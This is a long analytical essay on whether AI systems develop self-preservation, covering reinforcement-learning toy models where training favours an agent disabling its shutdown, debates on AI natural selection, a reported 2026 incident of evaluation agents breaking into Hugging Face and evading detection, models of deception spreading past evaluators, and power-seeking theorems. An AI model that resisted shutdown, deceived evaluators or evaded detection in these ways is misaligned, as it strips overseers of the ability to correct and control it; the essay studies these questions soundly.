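Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The technician switched the machine", and for simplicity the only possible words are "on" and "off". The model gives "off" a probability of 0.2, and the next word in the text is "off". Its loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The probability depends on a score, here ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39, and the slope of the loss with respect to that score is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent raises the score by 0.4 to about −0.99, which raises the probability of "off" to 0.27.

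In next-word prediction, a model's loss on a sentence doesn't depend on whether the model will be running tomorrow. Someone wrote the sentence before the model made its prediction, so the prediction can't change what comes next. If an engineer halts the training, the model gets fewer updates, but its loss on that sentence is no higher. Next-word prediction therefore gives no direct reward for staying on, although it can teach a model to write about machines that want to stay on.

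In reinforcement learning, the system's actions can affect how much reward it collects. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step of work in a 10-step episode, and it reads a notice that someone will end the episode after step 5. It can ignore the notice and earn 5 points, or use one step to disable the shutdown and earn 9. If it disables the shutdown with probability p, its expected reward is 5 + 4p.

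Suppose p starts at 0.01 and depends on a score, as the probability of "off" did. The expected reward rises with the score at a rate of 4p(1 − p), which is about 0.04 at first. With a step size of 1, one update averaged over many attempts raises p only from 0.0100 to 0.0104. Each increase makes the next one larger, and after about 30 updates the agent disables the shutdown more than half the time.

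The result depends on when the shutdown comes and how the designers score it:

| Situation | Points if the agent ignores it | Points if the agent disables it | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after step 5 | 5 | 9 | Disabling becomes more common |
| Shutdown after step 9 | 9 | 9 | None |
| Shutdown after step 10 | 10 | 9 | Disabling becomes rarer |
| Shutdown after step 5, but designers credit the lost points | 10 | 9 | Disabling becomes rarer |
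| Shutdown after step 5, and each step costs 1 point | −5 | −10 | Disabling becomes rarer |

Training directly strengthens shutdown resistance only when resisting yields more reward within the episode than stopping early does. The agent must also sometimes try resisting, because training can't reinforce an action that never happens. If no training episode contains a shutdown the agent could prevent, the reward favours neither resisting nor allowing it, and what the agent does when it first faces such a shutdown depends on how its other habits carry over.

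Drexler's statement that persistence is not part of the training objective is therefore true of next-word prediction, and of reinforcement learning when interruptions don't affect the reward. In the table's first row, the designers reward only work, so persistence isn't part of the stated objective there either, but training still favours an agent that prevents its own shutdown.

### What a reward does to a model

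In "Reward is not the optimization target", an essay on his site TurnTrout, Turner argues against describing an agent like the one in the first row as wanting points and having worked out how to get more of them. He says that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal intrinsically and above all else. In his account, a reward changes the network by strengthening the computations that led to it, and is not a statement of how good an outcome is. If a robot gets a reward for picking up rubbish, training reinforces whatever made it recognise rubbish, go towards it and put it away, and the robot need not know that there is a reward.

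Drexler similarly writes that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. If he and Turner are right, a machine that maximises its total future reward is a poor model of a trained system, which may just have habits that earned rewards in the past.

But Turner's account doesn't always make self-preservation less likely. The updates in the table's first row make an agent disable its shutdown whether or not it values points. This fits Palisade's suggestion that models learn to get around obstacles.

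His claim about what trained agents value is also harder to defend for a model that knows how developers train it, because such a model could deliberately aim for the reward. In a later defence on TurnTrout, he says that reading a model's written reasoning doesn't strictly settle the matter, and that researchers need more careful tests of its primary motivations.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a more general account. Its basic unit is a pattern of computation inside the model that influences the model's behaviour. Training keeps or strengthens some of these patterns because of the behaviour they lead to. Predicting a system's motivations therefore means tracing the consequences of each possible motivation and checking whether they increase that motivation's influence.

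Three coding models could each solve 95% of their training problems for different reasons. One wants high scores, one has habits such as rereading error messages, and one wants to survive until companies deploy it, when it could pursue an aim of its own. The third has good reason to solve the problems, because developers would change or discard it if it failed.

Drexler is right that training doesn't reward the third model for wanting to survive, but training doesn't penalise it either. Which of the three appears then depends on which motivations gradient descent finds easily and on small differences in performance. A model that thinks about its future during every problem may be slightly less accurate than one that just solves the problem, in which case training would favour problem-solving habits. Nobody knows how large that difference is in practice, so the behavioural selection model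 shows only that a system could acquire a wish to survive without being rewarded for surviving.

### The demand for agents

Critics of the claim that training won't produce agency usually start by arguing that training can favour planning without rewarding it directly, if planning is the only way to score well on the tasks. A reader quoted in Deep Dish's *Highlights* argues that strong enough reinforcement learning will select for agency because it is useful for the problems people want solved, much as evolution gave humans generally useful abilities that let them do physics, without selecting for physics itself.

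The author answers that reinforcement learning works best with clear rules and plentiful scores, so it will produce excellent specialised tools rather than a general agent. Ben Chugg, a podcast host quoted in the same post, adds that a theorem guarantees some neural network can approximate any given function. But that network may have to be exponentially large, and the theorem doesn't tell us whether training would find it. He is right that researchers have to look at the actual data and training methods, but this also makes the question empirical, and the evidence has changed since the post appeared in 2025.

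Another reader, Ali Afroz, replied that a convincing imitation of an agent would be just as dangerous as the real thing. The author agreed that this isn't fundamentally impossible, but compared it with a smashed coffee cup reassembling itself. The comparison is weak because developers are working hard to build agents, which, unlike broken cups, are expected to improve every few months.

People also want agents for practical reasons. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that users often can't specify every plan and sub-goal in advance, especially when the situation is uncertain, so it is much more convenient to give a system the end result and let it work out the rest. Constantin now thinks she underrated this sort of pressure. When people can make a lot of money by building the most powerful technology, she writes, difficulty and expense don't hold them back permanently.

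Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine (*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI*, 2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create sub-goals will adopt survival as one of them. Drexler could accept this and still object that Hinton assumes the kind of agent whose existence is in dispute. But this objection gets weaker as developers train systems to choose their own sub-goals, because Hinton's argument requires that ability.

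### How long a task AI systems can finish

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. In 2025 Deep Dish used METR's work to argue that agents were still limited. The best models could manage tasks that take people about an hour, but they did worse on messier, more realistic tasks and still struggled to order a burrito. The author acknowledged that performance on messy tasks was improving too.

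*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It also estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over 250 times GPT-4's figure.

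These numbers are imprecise, and the exact time horizons of the strongest current models are unknown. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks can't distinguish models well at that length, and it said the figures in its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

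A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, so the horizon doesn't show that the model can be trusted to work alone for that long. If failures came at a constant rate over the length of a task, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real failures probably don't follow so simple a rule, but the example shows that a model with a long horizon can still be far from dependable.

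Still, fixed habits alone aren't enough for many such tasks. The system has to notice when a program fails, work out why, try something else and return to the original task. This takes a good deal of agency, even if the system has nothing to lose. LeCun's 2019 description no longer fits such systems. The evidence is less informative about Constantin's requirement that goals survive a change in the system's picture of the world, because a system can finish most software tasks without such a change.

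Agents have also shown unwelcome initiative outside these tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Boudry denies that there was genuine deception in this case, but he supports hard limits on agents that work autonomously for long periods without proper guardrails, whether or not their agency counts as genuine.

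The attack is strong evidence that AI systems can carry out long, coordinated plans. It is much weaker evidence of a drive to survive, since the apparent aim was to learn about the scoring. An agent can be persistent about a task without caring what happens to itself afterwards, which is close to what Drexler would expect from a system trained on tasks.

### Whether long tasks reward staying on

Interruptions do reduce success rates more on longer tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of losing its work in each hour, it loses the work in about 1% of one-hour tasks and 15% of 16-hour tasks. Preventing the loss can therefore add up to 15 percentage points to its success rate on the longer task, and by the earlier estimate, a difference of that size would be distinguishable from chance after fewer than 200 attempts. Detecting the benefit of the same protective habit on the one-hour task would take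 about 40,000 attempts.

Most of these interruptions can happen without anyone wanting to switch the system off. Programs run out of memory, connections fail and sessions time out. Developers want an agent to save its progress and restart crashed jobs, and training will reward these actions if they help it complete more tasks. These actions count as self-preservation, though of a harmless kind.

Drexler can fairly say that such habits fall well short of a survival drive. The agent may protect its work only during a task, and designers can train it to respond differently to a crash and to an instruction to stop. But if they reward only finished tasks, training gives the agent no reason to treat the two differently, because both leave the work undone. Its response to an instruction to stop then depends on how many such instructions its training included and how the designers scored its responses,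 and companies seldom publish either.

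## The dispute over whether AI systems undergo natural selection

Developers train an AI system, then decide whether to release it, build on it or withdraw it. Customers decide whether to use it. If these decisions amount to natural selection, AI systems could acquire a drive to survive as animals did, even if training never rewarded such a drive.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from the comparison with evolution. In *Scientific American* in 2019, Zador and LeCun said that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among developers already subjects AI systems to natural selection, which will tend to make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* that people direct the process so closely that it is more like breeding dogs than the struggle for survival in the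 wild.

### What follows if AI did not evolve

Nearly every animal alive today comes from ancestors that had an urge to stay alive, but AI systems have no such ancestry. This is a good reason not to expect a system to have survival as a final goal just because it is intelligent.

Boudry and Friederich's argument about natural selection doesn't rule out survival as an instrumental goal. The coffee robot would have the same reason to disable its off-switch whether it had evolved or been built in a factory. Their paper leaves instrumental convergence out of its scope, so the case for it would stand even if everything else they say were right. Evolution is also indirectly relevant, because language models can imitate the fear of death in text written by humans, who did evolve.

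Boudry has since gone further, calling the instrumental convergence thesis a projection from biology in his essay for Human Progress. Until recently, the only goal-directed agents anyone knew were products of natural selection, so he thinks people assume that digital agents will have the same kind of goals. An animal's goals persist from one situation to the next and it resists attempts to override them, whereas a chess program's "goal" covers one game, or even one move, and no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. Boudry concludes in *What Does AI Want?* that people use the word "goal" for both the lasting drives of a creature with a sense of self and the narrow targets that programmers give to machines.

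Omohundro and Bostrom didn't infer self-preservation from animals, so their argument isn't refuted by Boudry's explanation of why people so easily imagine a machine that wants to live, though he may be right about that. His more important claim is that AI systems won't have goals that reach far enough into the future. But his two kinds of goal leave out many in between. To have a reason to preserve itself, for example, the coffee robot doesn't need a sense of self or permanent drives, only a goal that lasts until the coffee arrives.

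A reader commenting on Boudry's essay objected that agents' time horizons are growing quickly and that agents with fairly coherent long-term goals will probably arrive soon. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, made a related point in an exchange with Séb Krier of Google, saying that people inside the leading AI companies talk about their models' motivations because doing so is useful and helps with prediction. Boudry answers that the group assumes AI systems' behaviour can only be understood in terms of drives. His complaint about the word "drives" is fair, but he would still need to explain why an agent that can work towards one result for many hours would be indifferent to a shutdown that prevents it.

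He proposes that developers make every goal conditional. A system should pursue its task only while it is running and subject to further instructions, and any resistance to shutdown should set its reward to zero. Under that rule, the coffee robot, which has a 5% risk of shutdown, has an expected reward of 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − q if it disables the switch, where q is the chance that someone notices. The rule therefore deters the robot only if q is above 5%. The rule also applies to the goal that developers specify, but a system may learn a different goal in training.

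### Hendrycks's argument

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines might evolve and predicted that they would one day rule the world. Hendrycks made the idea of machine evolution more precise using conditions the biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970. Natural selection occurs in a population if its members differ, if the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and if offspring tend to resemble their parents in these respects. The conditions don't require genes or living things, so they can also hold for languages or computer programs.

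According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks applies them by arguing that many AI systems exist and differ, that some do better than others, and that developers carry features of the successful ones into later systems. He then argues that natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, and that altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or when others return the favour. He doesn't expect these circumstances to hold between people and far more capable AI systems. He expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules.

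A system can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything. Suppose two accounting programs do equally good work, but one arranges a company's records in a way that would make it take months to replace. Companies will tend to keep that program longer, and if its developer builds the next version from it, the behaviour spreads. This is self-preservation, even if the program has no information about the possibility of being replaced.

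But natural selection favours traits that lead to more copies, and surviving longer doesn't always do that. When a developer builds a new model from an old one and retires the old one, the old model has still left a descendant. A model that made the handover easy might leave more descendants than one that obstructed it, much as some organisms sacrifice themselves for their relatives. Hendrycks's argument therefore gives reason to expect self-preservation only where resisting replacement leads people to copy a system's design more often, as with the accounting program.

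### More and less Darwinian populations

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but regard those conditions as a bare minimum. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations on several scales and distinguishes clear cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones. Slime moulds are marginal because they have no clear division between reproductive cells and body cells, or between one generation and the next. Most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

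One scale is the accuracy of copying. In complex cells, copying DNA generally introduces at most one mutation per ten billion base pairs in a generation, which leaves a small supply of new variation for selection to act on. A digital copy may contain no errors, so the variation has to come from another source, and Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't identify one. Another scale is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, which is smooth when a small change in design makes only a small difference to success.

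The table also includes Boudry and Friederich's own scales, such as how many parents a system inherits from. They don't rate AI on every scale, so some of the AI entries are rough estimates.

| Scale | Clear Darwinian case | AI development now | AI systems that copy themselves without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with rare errors | Usually exact | Usually exact |
| Source of variation | Small, undirected changes | Engineers' redesigns and further training, often in large steps | Errors, or changes that the systems choose |
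| Fitness landscape | Fairly smooth | Uncertain, since a redesign may fail completely | Uncertain |
| Reproductive specialisation | Separate reproductive cells | Fairly high: developers copy stored weights, not running sessions | Depends on what the systems copy |
| Reasons for success | Mainly the individual's own traits | Its traits, but also price, marketing and the company's reach | Mainly its own traits |
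| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | From many sources, including rivals' published work | From one parent, unless systems exchange parts |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators | Nobody, or the systems themselves |

The scales don't matter equally, so adding up the scores wouldn't tell us much. When developers borrow freely from one another, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection has less effect, but a trait that helps a system get copied can still spread. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on the last row. If nobody does the selecting, any trait that produces more copies will spread, however much people dislike it, but people who do the selecting can refuse to copy a system that behaves badly.

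Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He shows that AI meets the minimal definition, which includes breeding by people, and then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of blind selection. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because, he argued, it has little theoretical importance in biology. This distinction doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but it does affect which traits spread, and on that point Boudry and Friederich have the better argument.

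### What domestication removes

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated by this standard. GPT-5, for example, exists because people decided to develop and release it, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

Their main example is dogs. Breeders killed many of the dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, and so produced gentle and obedient breeds. But they also bred fighting dogs when they wanted them. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", because an AI weapon that an army selects for killing efficiently is domesticated too.

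Dog breeding shows that selection can reduce aggression, but it is much less reassuring about self-preservation. A gentle dog still runs away from a fire and looks for food when it is hungry. Breeders had no reason to remove these tendencies, because a dog without them would be hard to keep alive. AI developers have a similar reason to favour some kinds of self-protection, since they want agents to save their work and recover from crashes. However, AI systems have no wild ancestor from which to inherit survival instincts, as dogs did from wolves, so developers may have less to remove.

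Three biologists and AI scholars who published a paper on "Evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* pointed out in a reply to Boudry that breeders can select only on what they notice. By Boudry's account, they think people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour because nobody will understand their inner workings. Boudry correctly answers that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, but he and Friederich also mention potatoes that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. They say that such accidents differ from a steady pressure towards selfishness. Hidden traits are worrying when they also help a system get chosen.

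Suppose that 1% of the models in use resist replacement, and that this leads people to copy them 15% more often than other models. Suppose also that safety tests catch and remove 10% of the resisters in each generation. A resister then leaves 1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035 copies for every copy an ordinary model leaves, and resisters become the majority after about 134 generations. If the tests catch 14%, a resister leaves only 0.989 copies, and resistance slowly disappears. Domestication works in this example if people catch more than about 13% of the resisters, and that threshold would be higher if resistance led to more copying.

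### What competition does to safety

Hendrycks expects competition to make developers less careful. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competition would lower its safety standards.

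Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well, but they see no reason why either difference should favour selfish systems. If anything, they expect wide use to bring more tests and rules, which would give people more ways to weed out bad behaviour.

The airline example depends on passengers hearing about crashes and then choosing another airline. Customers would probably notice a program that resisted being switched off, and most would stop buying it. They might not notice one that gradually made itself hard to replace, or they might take its growing role in the business as a sign that it was useful. Competition therefore gives developers a strong reason to remove open resistance to shutdown, but a much weaker reason to stop programs from making customers dependent on them.

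### Systems that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably evolve to resist shutdown if they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Such systems would be feral, like domesticated animals that escape and breed on their own. Boudry supports his three critics' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, although he adds that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and that viruses often become less deadly.

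Copying without supervision would also be much faster. In the earlier example, resistance took 134 generations to spread to most of the population. If developers produced two generations a year, that would take 67 years, and they would have plenty of chances to improve their tests. If programs copied themselves every hour, it would take less than six days.

Another reader of Boudry's essay argued that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had already broken down the boundary between domesticated and feral AI. The reader said the agents moved their control channels between public services and set up large numbers of short-lived computing environments to avoid detection. If so, they acted to keep themselves running, which is self-preservation. It isn't yet natural selection, which would require the agents to make copies that varied and to pass on differences that affected how many further copies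 they made.

AI systems might also choose their own successors. Boudry and Friederich expect an intelligent system to plan its evolution instead of leaving it to chance, so selection would still not be blind. Even if they are right, self-preservation can arise without blind selection. Bostrom argued that a system with a lasting goal would have a reason to choose successors that share it. The goal would then survive because the system planned for it, without any competition between copies.

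### A model of AI systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, April 2026) adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to systems that redesign themselves. In the model, each program has fixed probabilities of proposing various successors, and people can't change those probabilities. They control only fitness, defined as the amount of computing resources they give to a program's successors.

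Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, but a redesigned program may have little in common with the program that produced it. Harris therefore models the possible designs as an infinite branching tree in which no line of descent returns to an earlier program.

This removes biologists' guarantee that, without mutation, a population's average fitness never falls. Suppose half a population has fitness 1 and the other half has fitness 3, so the average is 2. After one generation, the fitter type makes up three quarters of the population and the average is 2.5. In Harris's tree, the average can fall because a program may propose only successors that are less fit than itself, and these may do the same.

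A program's long-term success in the model depends on its whole line of descent. Suppose program A has fitness 2 and all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants 1.5. After ten generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of about 38. Harris measures this success by a line's long-run growth per generation, which he calls the lineage exponent. A descendant's exponent can be lower than its ancestor's but never higher, because the ancestor's line includes everything the descendant produces.

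Harris adds assumptions about copying to find out when fitness must rise. A "locked" copy of a program is one that produces identical copies forever.

| Assumption | What happens to fitness |
|---|---|
| No restriction on successors | It may rise, fluctuate or fall towards zero |
| Every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a successor as fit as itself | Its long-run average has a minimum, but it may keep fluctuating |
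| Every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a locked copy, and fitness has an upper limit | The average approaches the highest value the programs can reach |
| Every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a locked copy, and fitness has no upper limit | The average repeatedly reaches ever higher values, but programs with low fitness may remain common |

Suppose the chance that a copy is locked is 10% and the highest possible fitness is 2. A locked line with fitness 2 doubles every generation. The programs that aren't locked can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation, because a tenth of their successors are locked. A locked line with fitness 1.5 also falls behind, and over 20 generations its size relative to the line with fitness 2 shrinks by a factor of about 315. Eventually, locked copies with nearly the highest fitness make up almost the whole population.

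So the designs that stop changing win in this version of the model. That looks like self-preservation, but Harris builds the ability to make locked copies into the model and doesn't show that it would evolve. Programs in the model also can't resist people who take away their computing resources. The model therefore supports Boudry and Friederich's view that a great deal depends on who controls reproduction.

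### When deception spreads

In reply to the comparison with domestication, Hendrycks argues that an AI system that knows how people select among systems could hide its selfishness until it is safe to show it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system might do this, but object that the reply assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation of systems would have to be slightly more selfish and deceptive than the last, without developers responding effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

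Harris shows how deception could build up even if no program starts out selfish. He supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from real capability and what it gains from deceiving the people who evaluate it. The two are inherited independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With locked copies and an upper limit on fitness, evolution pushes both capability and deception to the highest levels the programs can reach.

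If capability adds up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception adds up to 2, the best honest programs have a fitness of 10 and the best deceptive ones 12. Starting from equal numbers, the deceptive programs outnumber the honest ones by about 95 to 1 after 25 generations. But if evaluators caught and removed more than one in six deceptive programs in every generation, the honest ones would outnumber them instead. Harris leaves out this kind of response, communication between AI systems, and changes in how they design successors once they see what people reward. His result therefore rebuts the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that developers would fail to react.

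Boudry argues that a language model has nothing to gain from deception, because once it is in use, deceiving people doesn't affect its future copies. His three critics say that deception already emerges from training and that AI systems may soon use it to gain leverage over people. Boudry is right about a single conversation, which usually has no effect on how many copies of the model exist. But if users rate a model's answers and its developer uses the ratings to train or choose the next model, answers that mislead people into giving high ratings will affect how the next model behaves, even if the current model neither intends this nor is aware of it.

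Harris suggests giving out computing resources according to automatic tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling human evaluators, but he accepts that systems might still find ways to score well on the tests without doing what people want.

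## Formal results on how many objectives favour staying on

AI systems could have reason to protect themselves, even without natural selection, if staying in operation helps with almost any objective. Omohundro and Bostrom supported the claim that it does with examples such as AIs built to play chess or make paperclips. Other researchers have since tried to prove it by working out what share of all possible objectives an agent would achieve better by avoiding shutdown. The answer depends heavily on how they count objectives.

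### A toy count

Suppose a robot must choose between being off permanently and staying on permanently in the kitchen, the hall or the garden. If we know nothing about its objective, we might draw a reward for each of the four options independently from the same distribution. Each option is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so being off is best in a quarter of the draws and staying on is best in the rest. With 99 places to go instead of three, being off would be best in only 1% of draws.

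Staying on has the advantage because it gives the robot a choice. Suppose each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that picks the best of the three places averages 0.75, compared with 0.5 for being off. If someone else picked its place at random, the robot would average 0.5 whether on or off, and would prefer to be off in half of the draws.

The count also depends on what we treat as one situation. Suppose the robot can choose where to be when it shuts down, and its objective can reward being off in the kitchen differently from being off in the garden. There are then three ways of being off and three of being on, so being on is best under half of the possible objectives.

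### Where zero lies on the reward scale

In the toy count, the reward for being off varies from one objective to the next. In many reinforcement learning problems it is fixed at 0, because a system that is off stops collecting rewards. The robot then never prefers to be off if every other reward is positive, and always does if every other reward is negative. The table shows the cases in between, where each of the three places gets a reward drawn uniformly from the range in the left column.

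| Range of rewards for being on | Chance that a given place is worse than "off" | How often "off" is best of the four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 13% |
| −3 to 1 | 75% | 42% |
| −9 to 1 | 90% | 73% |
| −1 to 0 | 100% | 100% |

Negative rewards aren't exotic. A designer who wants a job done quickly might give the robot a penalty for every second it runs.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove that AIXI, when maximising its reward, behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that no real computer could run. It predicts what it will observe next, and its probabilities can add up to less than 1. For example, it might give a green light a probability of 0.6 and a red light 0.3. They interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability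 that the agent dies, since a dead agent observes nothing.

They then consider a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and some action offers a positive total, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Suppose the agent can either work for ten steps at a reward of 0.4 each or die immediately. Working brings 4 and dying brings 0, so it works. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, working brings −6, so it dies. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which action is best, but it does here because the value of death stays at 0, as it did for the machine that lost 1 at every step in the earlier discounting example.

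Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of making itself ever more intelligent. They admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

An agent that has to learn how dangerous its environment is can come to underestimate the danger, because it can't learn from its own death. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its environment is safe and a 50% chance that each step carries a 10% risk of death. Each step it survives is evidence of safety, and after 20 steps it gives the dangerous environment a probability of only 11%. AIXI eventually becomes certain that it will survive on its present course, even if the real risk never changes. It may still believe that something it has never tried,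 such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. An agent that learned about shutdown only from its own survival might therefore do too little to prevent it. A system that can read about shutdowns, or watch other systems being shut down, has better evidence. Martin and colleagues also warn that real agents may behave differently from the ideal ones they study.

In this work, the agent perfectly maximises whatever reward its designers set. Martin and colleagues don't ask which rewards are common, but their results rule out the claim that every reward maximiser acts to preserve itself, because designers can reverse this behaviour by shifting the whole range of rewards up or down.

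### Counting by swapping rewards

Alex Turner helped develop a way of counting objectives that doesn't rely on one particular distribution of rewards. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues remove the rewards from a Markov decision process and ask which actions would be optimal for most of the reward functions that could replace them. A reward function assigns a reward to each state.

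The definition of "most" compares the different ways of assigning the same list of rewards to the states. Some assignments make only staying on optimal, and others make only going off optimal. Staying on is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every list of rewards, the first group is at least as large as the second. In the toy example, the rewards 5, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Going off is optimal in the six where "off" gets the 5, and staying on is optimal in the other 18.

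This is a weaker sense of "most" than the everyday one. If the rewards are 5, 5, 5 and 0, there are only four ways to arrange them. In all four, the robot can get 5 by staying on, and in three it can also get 5 by going off. Staying on is therefore better in one arrangement and tied in the other three. This still counts as "most" because staying on is better in more arrangements than going off, which is better in none.

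The theorem also requires a symmetry between the sets of options that follow the two actions. Relabelling some states must turn every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. In the toy example, the labels "off" and "kitchen" can be swapped. For each arrangement in which "off" has the highest reward, the swap gives one in which the kitchen has it, so "off" can have the highest reward in at most half of the arrangements. Swapping "off" with the hall or the garden gives two more such arrangements, which lowers the share for "off" from a half to a quarter.

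To study shutdown, Turner and colleagues consider agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state if they could settle in others instead. By the same theorem, a robot tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room. It can pass through the centre and leave, but it can't leave a permanent shutdown, so a robot that would get more long-run reward elsewhere has to avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, if a ghost waits on the left, going left leads to "game over", while going right leaves thousands of long-run possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

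The theorem covers only long-run reward, not rewards collected on the way. If the discount factor is 0, only the next state's reward counts. If rewards are also drawn independently from the same distribution, "off" is as likely to be the best next state as any other single neighbour. An agent that gives little weight to future rewards therefore has little reason to keep its options open.

Turner and colleagues also measure an agent's power in a state, roughly as the best reward it could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown scores 1/2 and a state that offers a choice between two permanent end states scores 2/3. But seeking more power is not always optimal. In one of their examples, the route to the more powerful position is a detour, and only a third of randomly drawn reward functions make that route optimal.

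These results assume nothing about how an agent comes to have its goal. They count reward functions and assume that the agent already acts optimally for whichever one it has. The papers note that trained systems are rarely optimal, that designers try to choose good rewards, and that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others.

The vote also conflicts with the argument about zero. Suppose a designer sets a reward of −1 for being on in any of the three places and 0 for being off, so the robot gets the most reward by being off. Turner and colleagues' method gives this reward function one vote in four. The other three votes go to arrangements that give the robot 0 for standing in a certain place and −1 for everything else, including being off. Those arrangements are mathematically possible, but a designer who wants to discourage unnecessary running time has no reason to choose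 them.

### Systems that fall short of optimal

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They require only that changing some setting can redirect the decision-maker from one outcome to another. In one of their examples, a rule picks outcome A when a dial numbered from 1 to 6 is set to 1, and outcome B otherwise. The rule optimises nothing, yet five of the six settings lead to B. More generally, if A is a single outcome such as dying at once and B is a large set of outcomes open only to survivors, most settings of a redirectable decision-maker lead to something in B.

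This setup is closer to real AI systems, which act imperfectly but which people can direct to many different tasks. A setting determines the system's goal, and every setting counts equally. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that picks A at every setting, such as a system that accepts shutdown whatever task it has been given. Developers who want to avoid the theorem's conclusion could therefore try to make the response to a shutdown request independent of the task, but the mathematics doesn't show whether training can do this reliably.

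### Goals that fit the training

Training gives some information about a system's goals because it weeds out those that lead to bad performance. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only the goals consistent with the rewards in training, which they call the training-compatible goal set. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, it is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation.

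Thorstad explains how the proof works. Suppose developers train a cleaning robot in one building and then move it to another, where it can either shut down or enter rooms it has never seen. Any reward function that produces the right behaviour in the old building is compatible with the training, whatever rewards it gives to the new rooms and to being off. Suppose one such function makes shutdown the best choice, and we swap the rewards it gives to being off and to a new room that the robot can keep returning to. The swapped function fits the training equally well, because the robot never encountered either state before the move. If future rewards are weighted heavily enough, shutdown is no longer the best choice under the swapped function.

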